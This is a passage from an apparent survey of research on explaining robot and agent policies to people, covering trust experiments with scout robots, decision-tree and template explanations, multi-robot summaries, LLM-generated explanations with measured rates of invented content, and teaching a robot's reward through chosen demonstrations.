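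The study did not include observation explanations, so it cannot show whether listing the sensor readings would have improved decisions without hiding the fault. A list shows the camera's reading separately from the microphone's, which should make a broken camera easier to identify.

### A dog-like body and a promise to learn

The researchers expected students to trust the dog-like robot more, because people already trust real dogs. The students trusted it slightly less, rating it 3.96 on average compared with 4.10 for the robot on wheels, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The difference was larger after the first mission, at 3.58 compared with 4.39, and had disappeared by the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that students first assumed the machine-like robot had better sensors, then judged it by its behaviour instead. Appearance had no significant effect on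 compliance, correct decisions or either measure of understanding.

The promise to learn had no significant overall effect on any measure. After a mistake, the robot admitted that its assessment had been incorrect and added, "I will update my algorithms when we return to base after the mission." Trust was 3.13 with the promise and 2.86 without it when the robot gave no explanation, and 5.05 with the promise and 5.09 without it when the robot gave confidence figures. The difference between these two effects also fell just short of statistical significance.

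The students never saw the robot keep its promise, because the same camera fault continued until the end of the mission, when a new robot took over. The result is therefore weak evidence about apologies from robots that do improve. The message also didn't help the students with the next building. Pynadath and colleagues advise against such a promise unless the robot can carry it out, partly because three students had perfect missions with confidence figures only when the robot made no promise. With so few people, that pattern could be due to chance.

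### Explaining what the robot has learned

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) studied a scout robot that learned during the mission. Unlike the POMDP robots, it used model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and penalties which action works best in each situation, without modelling how the world produces those results. So it had no injury probabilities or sensor error rates to put into a template.

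Instead, the robot generated a decision tree from its current policy. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. For example, a simple tree might first ask whether the chemical sensor has detected anything. If it has, the decision is "dangerous", and if it has not, the next question might be about the microphone. The robot used the tree in two ways:

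- To explain a decision, it described the path that it had followed through the tree. If the chemical reading had settled the matter, the robot reported that reading with its recommendation.
- To explain its learning, it described how the latest update to its policy had changed the tree. After one mistake it reported that it had updated its model but would still make the same recommendation if the same readings came up again.

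This second message describes the policy beyond the current building. Participants who read it know that one bad result has not changed the rule and that the robot could make the same mistake again. The POMDP robot's promise to update its algorithms had not included this information.

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, analysed data from 148 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants in the experiment, each of whom searched 45 buildings in a single mission. One group received no explanations, another received explanations of the robot's decisions, and a third received explanations of both its decisions and its learning. The robot made the same five mistakes, two deadly and three harmless, in the same order for everyone, beginning at the sixth building.

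People who received both kinds of explanation complied significantly more and made significantly more correct decisions than either of the other groups. Explaining decisions alone did not produce this improvement. Gurney and colleagues report that the extra compliance seemed to come from people accepting the robot's advice to leave the gear off.

Higher compliance was useful here because people often rejected good advice. Participants made an average of 29.4 correct choices out of 45, or 65%, while someone who always obeyed the robot would have made 40. The military students, by contrast, accepted nearly all of the robot's wrong advice without explanations.

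It is less clear why explaining decisions alone did not help, when three sensor readings had helped people in 2016. One possible reason is that the 2016 message always listed all three readings, while a path through a decision tree includes only those the robot used. If the chemical sensor's reading is enough to decide, the path leaves out the camera and the microphone, so the participant cannot see whether the readings conflicted.

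No group received only the explanations of learning, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have worked without the other message. Some of the benefit might also have come from the robot acknowledging its mistakes, regardless of what it said about the tree.

Fernandes and Sardinha, in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, write that studies of explanations in human-agent collaboration have relied on hand-crafted policies in custom environments. They instead generate explanations from a learned policy that chooses among subtasks, and compare text and audio explanations in an established benchmark.

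### Trust ratings and the participant's own results

The military students' trust may have risen partly because they made better decisions. In their 2017 analysis of 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot in 2016, Wang and colleagues had already found that trust correlated more strongly with correct decisions than with compliance.

People who followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission had reported more trust at the end of the previous one. But after the robot made a mistake, following its advice was not a reliable sign of trust. People who followed a wrong recommendation and then the next, correct one reported no more trust than people who ignored both, and both groups trusted the robot less than people who rejected only the wrong one. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend less on believing the robot is right than on knowing when it is right.

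The correlations between trust and decision quality could be due to differences between the messages, because the analysis combined people who had received four different kinds. People who saw confidence figures or three sensor readings made better decisions and also reported more trust. Trust and decision quality could therefore be correlated across the whole sample even if they were uncorrelated among people who saw the same message.

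The 2023 reanalysis by Gurney and colleagues addresses this problem by comparing people who worked with the same version of the robot. Its statistical model is:

rating = constant + a × (share of correct choices) + b × (share of advice followed) + effect of the robot's version

The number *a* measures how much the rating changes with a person's success when the version and the compliance rate stay the same. It should be zero if people judge only the robot's scripted behaviour.

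The link between correct choices and benevolence ratings in the 2016 data appeared again with the learning robot. Each additional correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, so the model predicts that someone with 36 correct choices would rate the robot's benevolence 0.9 points higher than someone with 27.

The results for the other two traits were weaker. In the 2016 data, people who made more correct choices rated the robot's integrity higher, by about 0.08 points per correct choice, but this did not happen with the learning robot. The integrity scale was a rough measure, with only three items, including "I like the robot's values." Ratings of the learning robot's ability rose with correct choices, but adding people's own choices to the model did not significantly improve its predictions.

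Gurney and colleagues compare this pattern to the fundamental attribution error, in which people attribute events to someone's character and overlook the circumstances. Participants who did well may have been in a good mood and rated the robot kindly, while those who did badly may have preferred to blame the robot. The data don't show which explanation is right. The influence could also run the other way, since people who liked the robot from the start may have read its messages more carefully and made better choices. To separate the effects of mood and performance, the researchers propose an experiment that gives everyone similar results and then puts some people in a better mood than others.

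A higher trust rating in a study of explanations is therefore not independent evidence that people judged the robot more accurately. An explanation that improves decisions may raise trust simply because people are pleased with how the mission went. The military students' trust in the robot's ability rose by 2.08 points with confidence figures. If the relationship found for the learning robot also applied to them, their changes in correct decisions and compliance would account for about 0.8 of those points. This estimate is rough because it relies on a weak relationship from a different experiment, but it suggests that personal success could explain a substantial part of the increase, though not all of it.

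People in the scout missions found out almost immediately whether the robot had been right, but in many jobs that information arrives later. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* focuses on different types of delayed feedback, using trust reports that 53 people gave over several weeks of a visual search task. The model has ten predictors.

Asking people about trust before they meet the robot has not solved the measurement problem. Gurney and colleagues' comparison of predictors included a 12-item questionnaire, developed for online shopping, about people's general readiness to trust others. It did not predict later compliance in the 2016 data or among the military students. With the learning robot, people who scored one point higher complied about five percentage points less, the opposite of what the questionnaire's designers would expect.

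Early behaviour predicted later compliance better. People who followed the learning robot's first recommendation complied about 12 percentage points more in the remaining buildings than people who ignored it. Those who followed its advice immediately after its first mistake complied about 19 points more from then on than those who did not. Among the military students, the first choice also predicted later compliance, with a difference of about four points, but compliance over the whole first mission did not. The students worked with a different robot in each later mission, and it might or might not give a confidence figure.

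## Policy descriptions that robots generate automatically

The scout robot's sentences came from a model that already contained probabilities and rewards, and most of them described a single building. Many robots have no such model. They may run on hand-written rules or a neural network, and co-workers who can open the program may still not find the part that affects them. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe software that reconstructs a robot's policy from a record of its behaviour and describes it in English. The method applies to hand-written conditional logic and to reinforcement learning, whether the robot stores what it has learned in a table or in a neural network (deep reinforcement learning).

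### From a running program to a sentence

The method has six steps:

1. A programmer annotates the robot's code, marking the functions that count as actions and the variables that describe the situation. Whenever a marked function runs, the software logs the action and the current values of the variables.
2. The software builds an MDP from the log. Each combination of values becomes a state, and the counts show how often the robot took each action there and which state followed.
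3. To answer a question about an action, the software finds the states where that action dominates, meaning that the robot chose it more often than any other.
4. It describes these states with predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test that comes with a phrase, such as "I detect a part".
5. It shortens the description with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying yes-or-no formulas.
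6. It puts the remaining phrases into a sentence template.

One of Hayes and Shah's examples is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its log contains four states:

| Part detected | Belt running | Times it inspected | Times it waited | Dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45 | 5 | Inspect |
| Yes | No | 18 | 2 | Inspect |
| No | Yes | 0 | 70 | Wait |
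| No | No | 1 | 29 | Wait |

A worker asks, "When do you inspect?" Inspecting dominates in the first two states, so the full description is:

(part detected AND belt running) OR (part detected AND NOT belt running)

Quine-McCluskey represents each state as a row of digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two inspection states, 11 and 10, differ only in the second digit, so the belt makes no difference once the robot has detected a part. The algorithm merges them into 1–, where the dash stands for either value. Only "part detected" remains, and the template produces "I inspect when I detect a part." With more predicates, the algorithm keeps merging rows until no more will combine, then searches for the smallest set of merged rows that covers all the inspection states.

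If the robot had always waited while the belt was stopped, only row 11 would have counted as an inspection state. With no other row to merge with it, the sentence would have needed both conditions.

The short sentence leaves out how consistent the robot is. In this log, the robot inspected 63 of the 70 times it detected a part, or 90%. A worker who hears the sentence has no reason to expect that the robot will sometimes detect a part and skip the inspection.

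The software can answer two other kinds of question from the same log. For "Why didn't you inspect?", it compares the robot's state at that moment with the states where the robot usually inspects and reports the difference, for example that the robot did not detect a part. For "What will you do when the belt is stopped?", it finds the states where the belt is stopped and reports what the robot does in them. In this example, the robot inspects if it detects a part and waits if it doesn't.

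All three answers describe conditions without giving the robot's purposes, so a worker learns that the robot detected no part but not what it would have gained or lost by inspecting anyway. The scout robot could mention injuries and delays because its POMDP assigned values to them.

### Overstatement and understatement

A sentence overstates the policy when it covers states in which the robot does something other than the described action (false positives), and understates it when it leaves out states in which the robot takes that action (false negatives).

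Both errors can occur when the predicates miss something that matters to the robot. Suppose a larger log contains 20 states in which the robot detects a part. It inspects in 16 of them. In the other four the part is beyond the reach of its arm, so it waits. The belt is running in 11 of the 16 inspection states and in none of the other four. Three possible sentences would then have these errors:

| Sentence | False positives | False negatives |
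|---|---|---|
| "I inspect when I detect a part." | 4 | 0 |
| "I inspect when I detect a part and the belt is running." | 0 | 5 |
| "I inspect when I detect a part within reach." | 0 | 0 |

The last sentence is exact, but the software can produce it only if someone has written a predicate for reach. Otherwise, the designer has to choose which error to accept. A worker who wants to know when it is safe to put a hand on the belt needs a sentence without false negatives, because with them the arm could move when the worker expects it to stay still. False positives are worse for a worker who relies on the robot to catch defects, because some parts will pass without the expected inspection.

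Hayes and Shah evaluated the method by comparing its sentences with an expert's descriptions in three domains. This kind of comparison can show that a generated sentence contains what an expert would mention, but not whether a co-worker who reads it will correctly predict the robot's behavior or find a fault in the robot. Helping non-experts diagnose faults is nonetheless one of the uses that Hayes and Shah propose.

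### Explaining a team of robots

In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) extended the method to teams and tested the result on people. In their main example, an aerial robot and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, fight a fire and remove an obstacle. Some tasks need two robots at once.

The logic is much longer for a team of robots. Each robot has six predicates, which record whether it has detected or completed each of the three tasks, so a team of three has 18 yes-or-no variables. In the worst case, the computation Quine-McCluskey requires grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of variables, and 3¹⁸ is about 387 million.

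Boggess and colleagues therefore added a filter. A designer specifies in advance which robots and predicates matter for each task. For a question about rescuing the victim, the filter keeps only the two victim predicates for each robot. That leaves six variables, and 3⁶ is only 729. In a four-robot version of the task, the unfiltered method had not answered a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered method answered it in 31 milliseconds.

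The filter also improves the content of the answers. When the researchers asked when the aerial robot rescues the victim, the unfiltered answer required it to detect the victim while one of the ground robots did not detect the fire or did not detect the obstacle. Whether a ground robot detects the fire or the obstacle is irrelevant to the rescue. Quine-McCluskey searches for a short formula that separates the chosen states from the rest, and a coincidence in the log can separate them as well as a real cause can. The unfiltered answer also omitted the aerial robot's need for help from a ground robot, which the filtered answer included.

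The study had 116 participants, recruited through university mailing lists. Each answered six questions with filtered explanations and six with unfiltered ones. They typically saw a map and a one-sentence explanation about the robots, then had to work out what a robot would do. They averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, which included understanding, satisfaction and trust.

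The study had no group that answered without an explanation, but the published sample questions allow a rough estimate of the score from guessing. The "when" and "why not" questions have yes-or-no answers, and the questions about what a robot will do offer five actions. If all six questions followed these formats, a person who guessed would average 4 × ½ + 2 × ⅕, or 2.4 correct answers. The unfiltered sentences, which came from a direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method, were therefore probably no more useful than no explanation.

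The study shows that the filtered sentences contained the necessary facts in a usable form. Because participants could reread the sentence as they answered, it does not show that people would remember and apply those facts while working with the robots.

#### Summaries of the whole mission

Boggess and colleagues also generated a summary of the team's most likely mission. Their software gives each step in the model a length of −log(probability). Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path from start to finish is the most likely mission. A chart then lists which robots complete which task at each stage.

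The same 116 people answered two questions using this chart and two using an animation of the most likely mission. On average, they got 1.8 out of 2 right with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. But they rated the chart significantly higher only for completeness, and their average rating for understanding was no higher with the chart than with the animation.

#### Plans that the robots cannot carry out

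In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), the same researchers let a user propose a sequence of tasks and explained why the team could not complete it. A log alone is not enough to determine whether the team could complete the tasks, because the robots may be able to do things they have not yet done. If the model contains no mission that fits the user's plan, the software first runs more simulations, starting from the states that come closest to the plan.

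If the software still finds none, it looks for the first task that fails and uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to work out what is missing. It then corrects the plan and checks it again until it has explained every failure. In one example, the user's plan has the robots remove an obstacle first and then has one robot rescue a victim alone. The software reports that the robots must fight the fire before removing the obstacle, and that the rescue needs a second robot. In tests with up to nine robots, explaining an impossible plan took between 2 seconds and about 2 minutes.

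### Teams without a central controller

These methods assume that one central policy controls the whole team and has all the information. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) instead covers teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only nearby squares. The robots share no clock, so their logs may not show whether one robot fought a fire before or after another checked the stairs.

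The software handles this uncertainty with a Hasse diagram, a chart of tasks in which arrows show what must come first. It takes each robot's list of completed tasks, merges the entries for any task that robots completed together, and draws an arrow from each task to the next one on the same robot's list. For example, robot 1 might check the stairs and then help to rescue a victim, while robot 2 fights a fire and then helps with the same rescue. The diagram has arrows from the stairs and the fire to the victim, but none between the stairs and the fire, because nobody knows which came first.

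To answer questions, the software compares diagrams from many simulated missions and again uses Quine-McCluskey. It uses "must" for a condition if the order is certain and "may" if it is not. For example, it might answer that the robots must complete task A before task C and may also need to complete task B.

For nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams averaged 8 points and about 8 arrows, while a baseline that drew a separate graph for each robot needed 534 points and 525 arrows. This comparison overstates the diagrams' advantage, because each diagram describes one mission and the baseline covers 100. Each of the 100 missions produced a different diagram, so no single diagram could represent the team's usual behaviour.

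An explanation can also be accurate but of little use to a person because it says "may" too often. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the explanation of when robots perform a task contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

#### Two user studies

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, with an average age of about 23. For each of the three most common plans, participants saw a table of which robots do which tasks and a list of rules about task order, but not the diagrams themselves. For comparison, they also worked with the baseline's separate graphs. Each person answered six questions with each kind of summary, such as whether one task must always come before another.

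Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. The researchers told them their scores before asking for ratings, but completeness was again the only rating that was significantly higher for the new summaries. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the baseline's familiar flowchart layout. They also point out that the baseline can mislead, because combining the most likely plan for each robot on its own may not give the most likely plan for the team.

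The explanations had a larger effect in a study where 21 people answered two questions of each type (when, why not and what) with the new explanations and two with a baseline. The baseline applied Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately and merged the answers. People answered significantly more questions of all three types correctly with the new explanations. The average gain was between two and three times its standard deviation across participants, so most people must have improved. They also rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven scales and took no longer to answer.

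However, the test favoured the new method. One sample question offers "maybe" as an answer, and another asks for every task that could happen next. An explanation that separates "must" from "may" states these answers almost directly, while the baseline lists only what is certain. A participant who understood the baseline perfectly and trusted it would still have got some of these questions wrong. The result supports including uncertainty in explanations of such teams, because their behaviour is uncertain. It doesn't show that participants read the baseline less carefully or understood it less well.

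### Decision trees that a language model puts into words

A template can produce only the phrases that someone has written for it. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a large language model to write the explanation instead. They tested this method in a simulated rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues the victims underneath.

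First, the software trains a decision tree to copy the agent's policy, a process called distillation. A tree that copies imperfectly can reach situations the original agent rarely meets, where the tree has no examples to follow. The software therefore lets the tree act, records what the original agent would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and trains the tree again with these extra examples.

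Second, for each decision that needs an explanation, the software lists the conditions on the tree's path to the chosen action, as the learning scout robot did. This list is called the decision path. Third, the language model receives a task description, instructions for reading the decision path, three sample explanations by a human expert, and finally the path and the action.

A decision path alone is hard to read. One example in the prompt has 32 conditions, most of them about rooms without rubble and rooms where the engineer is not. The expert's sample explanation reduces these to one main point, that the engineer is probably moving east to reach a room with rubble. The purpose of clearing the rubble is an inference, because the tree records only that the agent checked for it.

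The path covers only one decision, rather than all the states where an action dominates, as Hayes and Shah's formula does, so it works less well for predicting what comes next. For an engineer or medic that cleared rubble and rescued victims immediately, the language model predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time when the agent was about to finish its current goal. The path contained little information about what the agent would do after finishing that goal.

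#### How closely the tree matches the agent

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, report that in the rescue task the tree chose the same action as the original agent between 83% and 96% of the time for the agents that explored or cleared rubble. The two matched 78% of the time in a version of Pac-Man and 75% of the time in a simple navigation task.

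The system explains an agent's action only when the tree selects the same action, so some decisions get no explanation. For the engineer that explored first, the tree selected a different action for about one decision in six. These may be the decisions that puzzle a teammate most, since the tree could not reproduce them. A matching action also does not prove that the agent chose it for the reason shown in the tree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that an approximate explanation can still be useful, just as people predict one another with imperfect ideas of how others think.

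#### Predicting the agent's next move

The 2025 study had 29 participants, mostly students. They watched an animation of an agent without knowing which strategy it followed, predicted its next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. The explanation was one of four kinds:

- the language model's account of the decision path
- the language model's account based on a sample of the agent's past situations and actions
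- the decision path itself, which a template turned into text
- an explanation by a human expert

People predicted significantly better with the language model's account of the path than with the sample-based account, the template or no explanation. The three odds ratios were about 4, 14 and 18. If people were right half the time with one of the alternatives, an odds ratio of 4 would mean they were right 80% of the time with the language model's account, and a ratio of 18 would mean about 95%. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison, so it is unclear which alternative was weakest.

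The template and the language model both produced their text from the same decision path, so comparing the two best isolates the language model's contribution. People could use the information in the path better once the language model had selected the important parts. Other researchers have compared trees with text directly.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the language model's explanations and the expert's, and concluded that the two performed equally well. The data cannot establish equal performance, because the test depended on only 16 cases in which a person predicted correctly with one kind of explanation and incorrectly with the other. It could easily have missed a moderate difference.

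#### Preference and usefulness

People did not always prefer the explanations that helped them predict the agent's behavior. In the 2025 study, they preferred the expert's text to the language model's account of the path, although they predicted about equally well with either. They showed no significant preference between the path account and the sample-based explanation, even though the path account led to much better predictions. In interviews, some participants said the sample-based explanations did not fit the agent's strategy but could have been valid for a different agent, so they accepted them.

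The earlier study, in 2023, had somewhat different results. Its 40 participants made 1,106 choices between pairs of explanations. They preferred the path account to both the sample-based account and the template, and did not prefer the expert's text to it. Neither study measured whether people worked better with the agents, because participants only watched them.

### Content that the language model invents

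An explanation with an invented reason could mislead a teammate more than no explanation would. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in 0% to 15% of those based on a decision path, depending on the agent and situation. When GPT-4 was given only the current situation, the rate was between 12% and 60%.

They also checked whether the explanations identified the agent's strategy. For the first two strategies below, they chose situations where both led to the same move, so the move alone could not show which one the agent was following.

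| Agent's strategy | With the decision path | With sampled past decisions | With only the current situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rubble and rescue victims immediately | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore every room first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow a fixed route and ignore everything else | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that a rescue agent would rescue people as soon as possible. It was often right about agents that did so and almost always wrong about the others. Each percentage comes from only 20 explanations, but the differences are large.

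GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models might learn more from the sampled decisions, but a better model would not solve the problem in the last column. When two strategies produce the same move, the current situation does not show which one the robot is using, so any confident statement about the strategy is a guess.

Readers may find such a guess convincing because they make the same assumption. Zhang and colleagues noticed that participants also often expected agents to clear rubble and rescue victims immediately. In a 2023 study, about half of the sample-based explanations contained invented content, but people chose these about as often as the ones without it.

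In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark false information and faulty reasoning. The marks were not significantly related to the actual errors, and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented content. The evidence for this is weak because the estimate is so uncertain. The estimated odds of marking an explanation were 1.6 times higher when it contained an error, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 10, so people may notice nothing or a good deal. Actual errors also had no significant effect on how well people predicted the agent, possibly because some of them concerned details that did not affect the next move.

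Zhang and colleagues recommend preventing errors at the source instead of relying on readers to catch them. The decision path prevents errors only about the decision it describes. When GPT-4 predicted the agent's next move, 8% to 20% of its answers contained invented content, even with the path.

Follow-up questions also take the language model beyond the decision path. In a 2023 study, ten participants could chat with the model for five minutes after each explanation. They often asked what the agent would do in a different situation. Wachowiak and colleagues found that people consider such hypothetical questions especially important. Participants found the chat helpful when the agent explored first, but not when it did what they expected and cleared rubble immediately. Without a decision path, GPT-4 misidentified the explore-first strategy more often than any other strategy.

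## Predicting a policy from decision trees, sentences and examples

Researchers can present the same policy as a diagram, a paragraph, a few lines of code or a set of examples. They compare these forms by asking people to predict what the agent will do next. In the experiments below, participants watched an agent and predicted its moves but had no task to complete with it, so their scores don't measure teamwork.

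### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed people a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each person received the car's policy in one of four formats:

- Tree: a decision tree, drawn as a diagram.
- Basic text: a paragraph that a template produced from the tree.
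- Modified text: the same content in simpler language, with indentation.
- Program: the same rules as if-else statements, as in computer code.

Every format contained the complete policy, so differences in the results come from the presentation. With the three-level tree, a reader could find the car's action in any situation by answering three questions. Because the tree was the policy itself rather than an approximation of a neural network, anyone who read it correctly would predict correctly.

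The researchers recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first watched a one-minute video in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed, although it followed the same policy in both. They then watched four eight-second clips. After each one they chose the car's next actions from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with the explanation. The main score compares the two attempts:

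score = Σ (confidence after × correctness after) − Σ (confidence before × correctness before)

Correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. For example, someone who is wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with 0.8 gains 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question. The total can range from −8 to 8.

People with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher. This score can rise without new understanding, because a person who was right both times gains points by becoming more confident. The number of correct answers doesn't depend on confidence. After adjustment for their first attempt, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than people with the modified text, and 1.1 more than people with the basic text. Based on the standard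 error, the estimated range for the lead over the modified text is roughly 0.5 to 2 questions.

No group answered twice without an explanation, so the study cannot show how much people gained from the explanation and how much from seeing the clips a second time. This does not affect the comparison between formats, because everyone saw the clips twice.

The tree may have worked better because the policy was small. A reader can ignore most of a three-level tree, which would be harder with a 32-condition path like the one in the rescue task. It is also harder to read a tree while working with the agent, as in the study by Paleja and colleagues.

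### Preferred and effective formats

People rated the modified text as more useful than the tree or the program, although they predicted worst with it. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that people find language more usable than trees. The evidence for this is narrow, because the tree was rated below the modified text only on perceived usefulness. People rated the tree and both texts as easier to use than the program, and the researchers report no reliable difference in ease of use between the tree and the texts. The format had no significant effect on trust.

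Each person in this study saw only one explanation format, and the survey asked about "this explainable agent", for example whether using it would improve their performance. People who read the text had no tree to compare it with, so they could have been satisfied with an explanation that worked poorly for them. But preferences also did not follow prediction scores when Zhang and colleagues let people compare explanations directly.

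A designer who relied on the survey would pick the modified text, and users would then make about a quarter to a third fewer correct predictions. But the tree would not help people who refuse to use it. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), an earlier report on the same 231 people, reports that one participant who struggled with the tree suggested animating its rules on the video. Tambwekar and Gombolay favour adapting the format to the user. They cite a 2024 study by Silva and colleagues in which explanations that balanced preference with performance led to fewer cases of inappropriate compliance than those that followed preference alone.

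#### Programming experience and a crash

People with little computer-science experience did relatively better with the modified text. As experience increased, performance with both texts fell relative to performance with trees and programs. Experienced people also rated the texts above the program by a smaller margin. One participant called the program "functionally useless", and Tambwekar and Gombolay report that it often confused people who had never programmed.

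The tree's lead probably did not come from programmers alone, since only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer-science experience. If the tree had helped nobody else, those 46 would have needed an average lead of almost 13 points out of a possible 16 to produce the overall lead of 2.5. Participants rated their own experience, so we cannot tell from the study how much programming skill a person needs before a tree or a program becomes the better choice.

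Watching the car crash worsened people's attitude to the agent, as measured by items such as whether using it would be pleasant. It did not change their prediction scores or their ratings of usefulness and ease of use. The researchers suspected that it also affected trust, but the trust data did not meet the assumptions of their statistical test.

#### Reading a tree without understanding the agent

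A person can correctly predict an agent's action from a decision tree without understanding the agent. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree for an agent that plays the video game Ms Pac-Man and asked them to work out its action in four situations. The tree tests 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08, so the answer is action 7. A person can follow these steps correctly without knowing whether feature 13 is related to a ghost.

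Qian and colleagues tested only decision trees, and scored people on whether they reached the tree's answer. The trees are also imperfect copies of the original agents. One, for a game about landing a spacecraft, matched the agent's action in only 78% of situations.

### Inferring a reward from examples

A robot can also teach its policy by showing what it does in selected situations. This method suits robots that maximise a reward, because a person who knows the reward can work out what the robot will do in situations it has not shown. If the robot stated the reward values instead, the person would still have to calculate the best path from them.

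Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Lee, Admoni and Simmons, at Carnegie Mellon University, assume that people do something similar when they watch each other. For example, a manager who sees a new worker arrive on time every day infers that the worker values punctuality and will be on time for other events. The researchers describe the reward as a weighted sum, R = w · φ, where φ lists features such as crossing mud or taking a step, and w gives the weight of each. Their participants know the features and have to infer the weights.

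#### Two demonstrations on a grid

One of their robots delivers packages on a grid and loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. The learner knows the penalty for a step but not the penalty for mud. In the two grids below, whose path lengths are invented, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one patch of mud. Going around the mud takes six steps in grid A and eight in grid B. The table shows the total points lost on each route under three possible mud penalties.

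| Cost of mud | Grid A: through / around | Best route in A | Grid B: through / around | Best route in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 6 | Through | 5 / 8 | Through |
| 3 | 7 / 6 | Around | 7 / 8 | Through |
| 6 | 10 / 6 | Around | 10 / 8 | Around |

The robot goes around the mud in grid A, which rules out a cost of 1. It goes straight through in grid B, which rules out a cost of 6. Only a cost of 3 fits both demonstrations.

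The general rule is that the robot's path must earn at least as much as any alternative:

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

μ is the number of times each feature occurs on a path. In grid A, the robot's path has no mud and six steps, and the alternative has one mud patch and four steps. The inequality becomes −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0, and since w_step is −1, the penalty for a mud patch must be at least 2. The same method applied to grid B shows that the penalty is at most 4.

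Mud penalties such as 2.5 and 3.5 points per patch are still possible. Without diagonal moves, a detour always adds an even number of steps, so a single patch of mud cannot narrow the range further, but three patches with a detour of eight extra steps could. The robot would lose 9 points crossing the mud and only 8 taking the detour, so it would go around, showing that the penalty is at least 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.67, points per patch.

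### Informative examples that people find hard to use

The width of the remaining range measures how informative a demonstration is. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) used this measure in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to select demonstrations for 162 people in two experiments. The researchers disguised mud and other objects as coloured shapes so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about the real objects. After watching the demonstrations, participants drew the path they expected the robot to take in new grids.

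The measure was a good gauge of test difficulty. A path that is best only under a narrow range of weights should be hard to predict, and people drew the best path in 89% of easy tests, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

Choosing demonstrations by their theoretical informativeness worked poorly. In the experiment with 54 people, those who saw the most informative demonstrations got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the least informative. The differences were not significant, but people also rated the theoretically most informative demonstrations as the least informative. They saw only two or three demonstrations in each task, and a single demonstration that determines several weights at once may be too much to take in.

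In the other experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. Removing irrelevant objects and keeping consecutive grids similar raised scores on hard tests from 31% to 45%, although people reported more mental effort and puzzlement. Ordering the examples from easy to hard worked no better than the reverse order.

Lee and colleagues suspected that their software was comparing the robot's path with the wrong alternatives. It generated each alternative by changing one action on the path and then having the robot take the best route from there. Someone who has just watched the robot avoid mud in grid A will probably expect it to go all the way around in grid B, so the direct route is surprising. The software did not include that full detour among its alternatives.

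*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) tested the revised method with 216 people. The method first samples weights that the learner might have in mind and works out the path each set of weights would produce. It then picks the demonstration that conflicts with these expectations in the most informative way. Scores on hard tests rose from 37% to 44%, but scores on easy tests fell from 90% to 83%, and there was no significant overall gain. The new examples also took more mental effort. The researchers suggest that the first few examples may have departed too far from what people expected.

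### Testing the learner and choosing the next example

In these experiments the robot chose all its examples in advance and could not tell when a learner had misunderstood one. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests to the lessons:

1. The robot demonstrates one idea, such as the limits on the cost of mud.
2. The learner predicts its path in a new grid.
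3. After a wrong answer, the robot shows the correct path, gives a simpler demonstration of the missed idea and sets another test.
4. If the learner is wrong again, tests and corrections continue until an answer is right. The next lesson then begins.

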